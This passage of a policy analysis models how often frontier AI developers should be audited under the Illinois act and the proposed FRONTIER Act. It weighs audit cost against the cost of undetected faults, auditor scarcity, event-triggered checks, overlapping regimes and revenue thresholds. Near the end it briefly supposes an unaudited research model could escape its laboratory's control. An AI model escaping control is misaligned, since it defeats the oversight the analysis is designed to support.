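With K at $2 million, a yearly audit is best if λh is $4 million, meaning that the cost of undetected faults grows from zero just after an audit to $4 million a year by the next. That final rate equals the expected cost of a 0.4% yearly chance of losing $1 billion. The average rate over the year is half that, so the chance of such a loss between audits is about 0.2%.

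A loss of $1 billion is a useful benchmark because the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act both use that amount of property damage in defining a catastrophic risk. Other estimates of the chance give these results:

| Yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, one year after an audit | λh, $ million a year | Best interval | Extra cost of yearly audits, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2 years | 0.5 |
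| 0.4% | 4 | 1 year | 0 |
| 1.6% | 16 | 6 months | 2 |
| 6.4% | 64 | 3 months | 18 |
| 25.6% | 256 | 1½ months | 98 |

Auditing too rarely costs much more than auditing too often. If the true chance is 0.1%, yearly audits waste half a million dollars a year per developer. If it is 6.4%, they cost $18 million more than quarterly audits would. A lawmaker who thinks both chances are equally likely should therefore choose an interval of about four months, which is best for the average λh of $32.5 million.

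The answer also depends on the price of an audit, K. A yearly interval is best when λh is twice K. For a $1 billion loss, that means a 0.1% chance if each audit costs $500,000 and a 2% chance if it costs $10 million. Larger disasters change the result even more. If the loss were $1 trillion, perhaps from an engineered pandemic, a chance of only one in 250,000 a year would justify yearly audits at $2 million each. Anyone who thinks the risk from undetected faults grows faster than that should want more frequent audits.

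At the same price, the FRONTIER Act's six-month maximum would be the best interval if λh were $16 million. A shorter interval makes sense for very large developers because they probably have more capable models and more users, but their assessments may also cost more. If each assessment cost $8 million, λh would have to be $64 million for six months to be the best interval.

### What the calculation leaves out

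None of this proves that yearly audits are too rare. People who think λh is low can point out that developers also test their own models, report incidents and fix many faults before an outsider sees them. Others can cite the Hugging Face incident and the possibility of much larger losses as reasons to think it is high. One incident gives only a loose estimate of how often serious faults arise, and little information about what a worse incident would cost.

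The relevant λh also includes only faults that the audit can find and the developer will repair. Suppose a developer's total λh is $40 million, but a compliance audit can reveal only a tenth of it. A yearly audit would be best for that tenth, even though the total risk is high. The risk from the faults behind the other $36 million would keep growing until someone found them another way. Illinois might therefore reduce harm more by widening what the auditor examines than by shortening the interval.

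A fixed interval in a law can also go out of date. Illinois left about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first required audits. If λh were $4 million at the start and doubled every four months, it would be about $90 million by January 2028, and the best interval would be two and a half months. Capability is too rough a guide to risk to predict such growth. If it did happen, the Illinois act's only means of adjusting is a yearly state report, starting in 2029, that may recommend changes to the law. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act could shorten its interval immediately.

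A lawmaker who preferred a strict limit on the chance of a disaster could accept yearly audits only if serious faults were very rare.

### Yearly audits, triggers or both

A yearly date is predictable, so developers can prepare documents and set aside staff, auditors can hire people, and regulators can see at once who has missed an audit. Reports covering the same year are also easier to compare across companies if auditors apply the same standard.

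That standard does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, warns that third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures. Otherwise, two annual reports could reach different conclusions because the auditors asked different questions.

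The limited number of auditors is a stronger reason to start with yearly audits. Suppose ten developers need audits, and each audit takes ten people three months. Yearly audits would need 25 full-time staff, while quarterly ones would need 100, a large share of the few hundred people now in the field. The Illinois duty starts on the same day for every developer that already qualifies, which could create a queue for auditors. Mondaq suggests that developers hold trial audits before 2028 to find problems early, which would also spread out demand.

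The case for triggering audits by events, such as a major release, is that fixed audit dates don't depend on what developers do. If a company is audited every January and releases a major model in February, an audit soon after the release would find the same faults eleven months before the scheduled one.

But whoever defines the trigger has a lot of power. Illinois lets each developer explain in its own plan how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require a new public report. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write the criteria within 180 days. The Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. This definition covers some dangerous changes that leave the model itself the same, but the department would need to clarify how the criteria treat retraining.

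A worked example shows when a mix is better. Suppose λh is $16 million, with three-quarters coming from faults introduced by four major changes a year and the rest from faults that arise without any visible change. A full audit costs $2 million. A small check after a major change costs $300,000 and finds two-thirds of the faults from that change. The next full audit finds the rest.

| Schedule | Audits and checks, $ million a year | Undetected faults, $ million a year | Total |
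|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit every year | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Full audit every six months | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Full audit straight after each major change | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Yearly full audit, and a small check after each change | 3.2 | 4 | 7.2 |

The mix is only slightly cheaper than the other options here. If each small check cost $500,000, the mix would cost the same as full audits every six months. If the developer called half of its major changes minor and avoided the checks, the total would rise to $8.6 million. The small checks must therefore be cheap, and someone other than the developer must be able to challenge how it classifies a change.

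Some politicians think outside audits are not enough, however often they happen. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. Government review could come closer to a true release audit, since a government can block a release, but it would also make every submission wait for the same reviewer.

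### When several audits overlap

Illinois, the federal government and the EU may eventually each require a developer to be audited. Suppose all three require a similar yearly audit costing $2 million, and λh is $16 million. If the three audits happen in the same month, the total cost of audits and faults is $14 million a year. A single audit accepted by all three authorities would reduce the total to $10 million. Keeping three audits but spacing them four months apart would reduce it to $8.7 million, because audits would catch faults sooner.

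Duplicate audits therefore waste money mainly when they happen at the same time or repeat the same tests. Illinois would let a developer comply through a federal law with equivalent or stricter audit requirements, which avoids paying the fixed cost K twice. An authority that accepts another's audit should still consider whether the money saved could fund a second, narrower audit later in the year.

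### Does a fixed cost punish small companies?

A $2 million audit costs 20% of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $10 million, 0.4% for one at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and 0.04% for one with $5 billion. Lawyers, secure rooms and staff time similarly take a larger share of a small company's revenue, because it needs many of the same things as a large one. Schruers also warned that differing state rules could burden small businesses most and lead some services to leave states where compliance is too difficult.

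Lawmakers address the fixed cost of audits mainly by exempting small companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says that the FRONTIER Act covers only a handful of companies because it ties coverage to large investments in AI. A developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years to need the Act's yearly audit, and three $2 million audits would cost 0.6% of that. The revenue threshold is only $50 million over the same three years, so the audits could take 12% of revenue at a company that just meets it. Investors would notice that expense, but it would be small compared with the cost of building the models.

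The Illinois act requires a full audit of a company with $501 million in revenue but none of a company with $499 million. A company just below the threshold therefore has a reason to delay sales or keep a product off the market until the next year. Increasing the audit's scope gradually with revenue would weaken that incentive, though it would not remove the fixed cost.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act would require an audit of a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a model for its own research and earned nothing from it, even though thieves could steal the model or it could escape the laboratory's control. The square-root rule does not include revenue, so a small company with the same K and λh as a large one should have the same interval. If the company cannot afford the audit, a government could pay for it, as some already do when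 their institutes test models.

Large companies could still gain an advantage if auditors are scarce. The Amuse on X newsletter argues that a shortage of licensed auditors could keep new competitors out just as a ban would. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Existing very large developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, and a federal watchdog would report every year on capacity and barriers to entry. Once the system was running, a company that newly passed the threshold would have only 90 days to hire an auditor, so it might have to compete for one with the world's largest developers.
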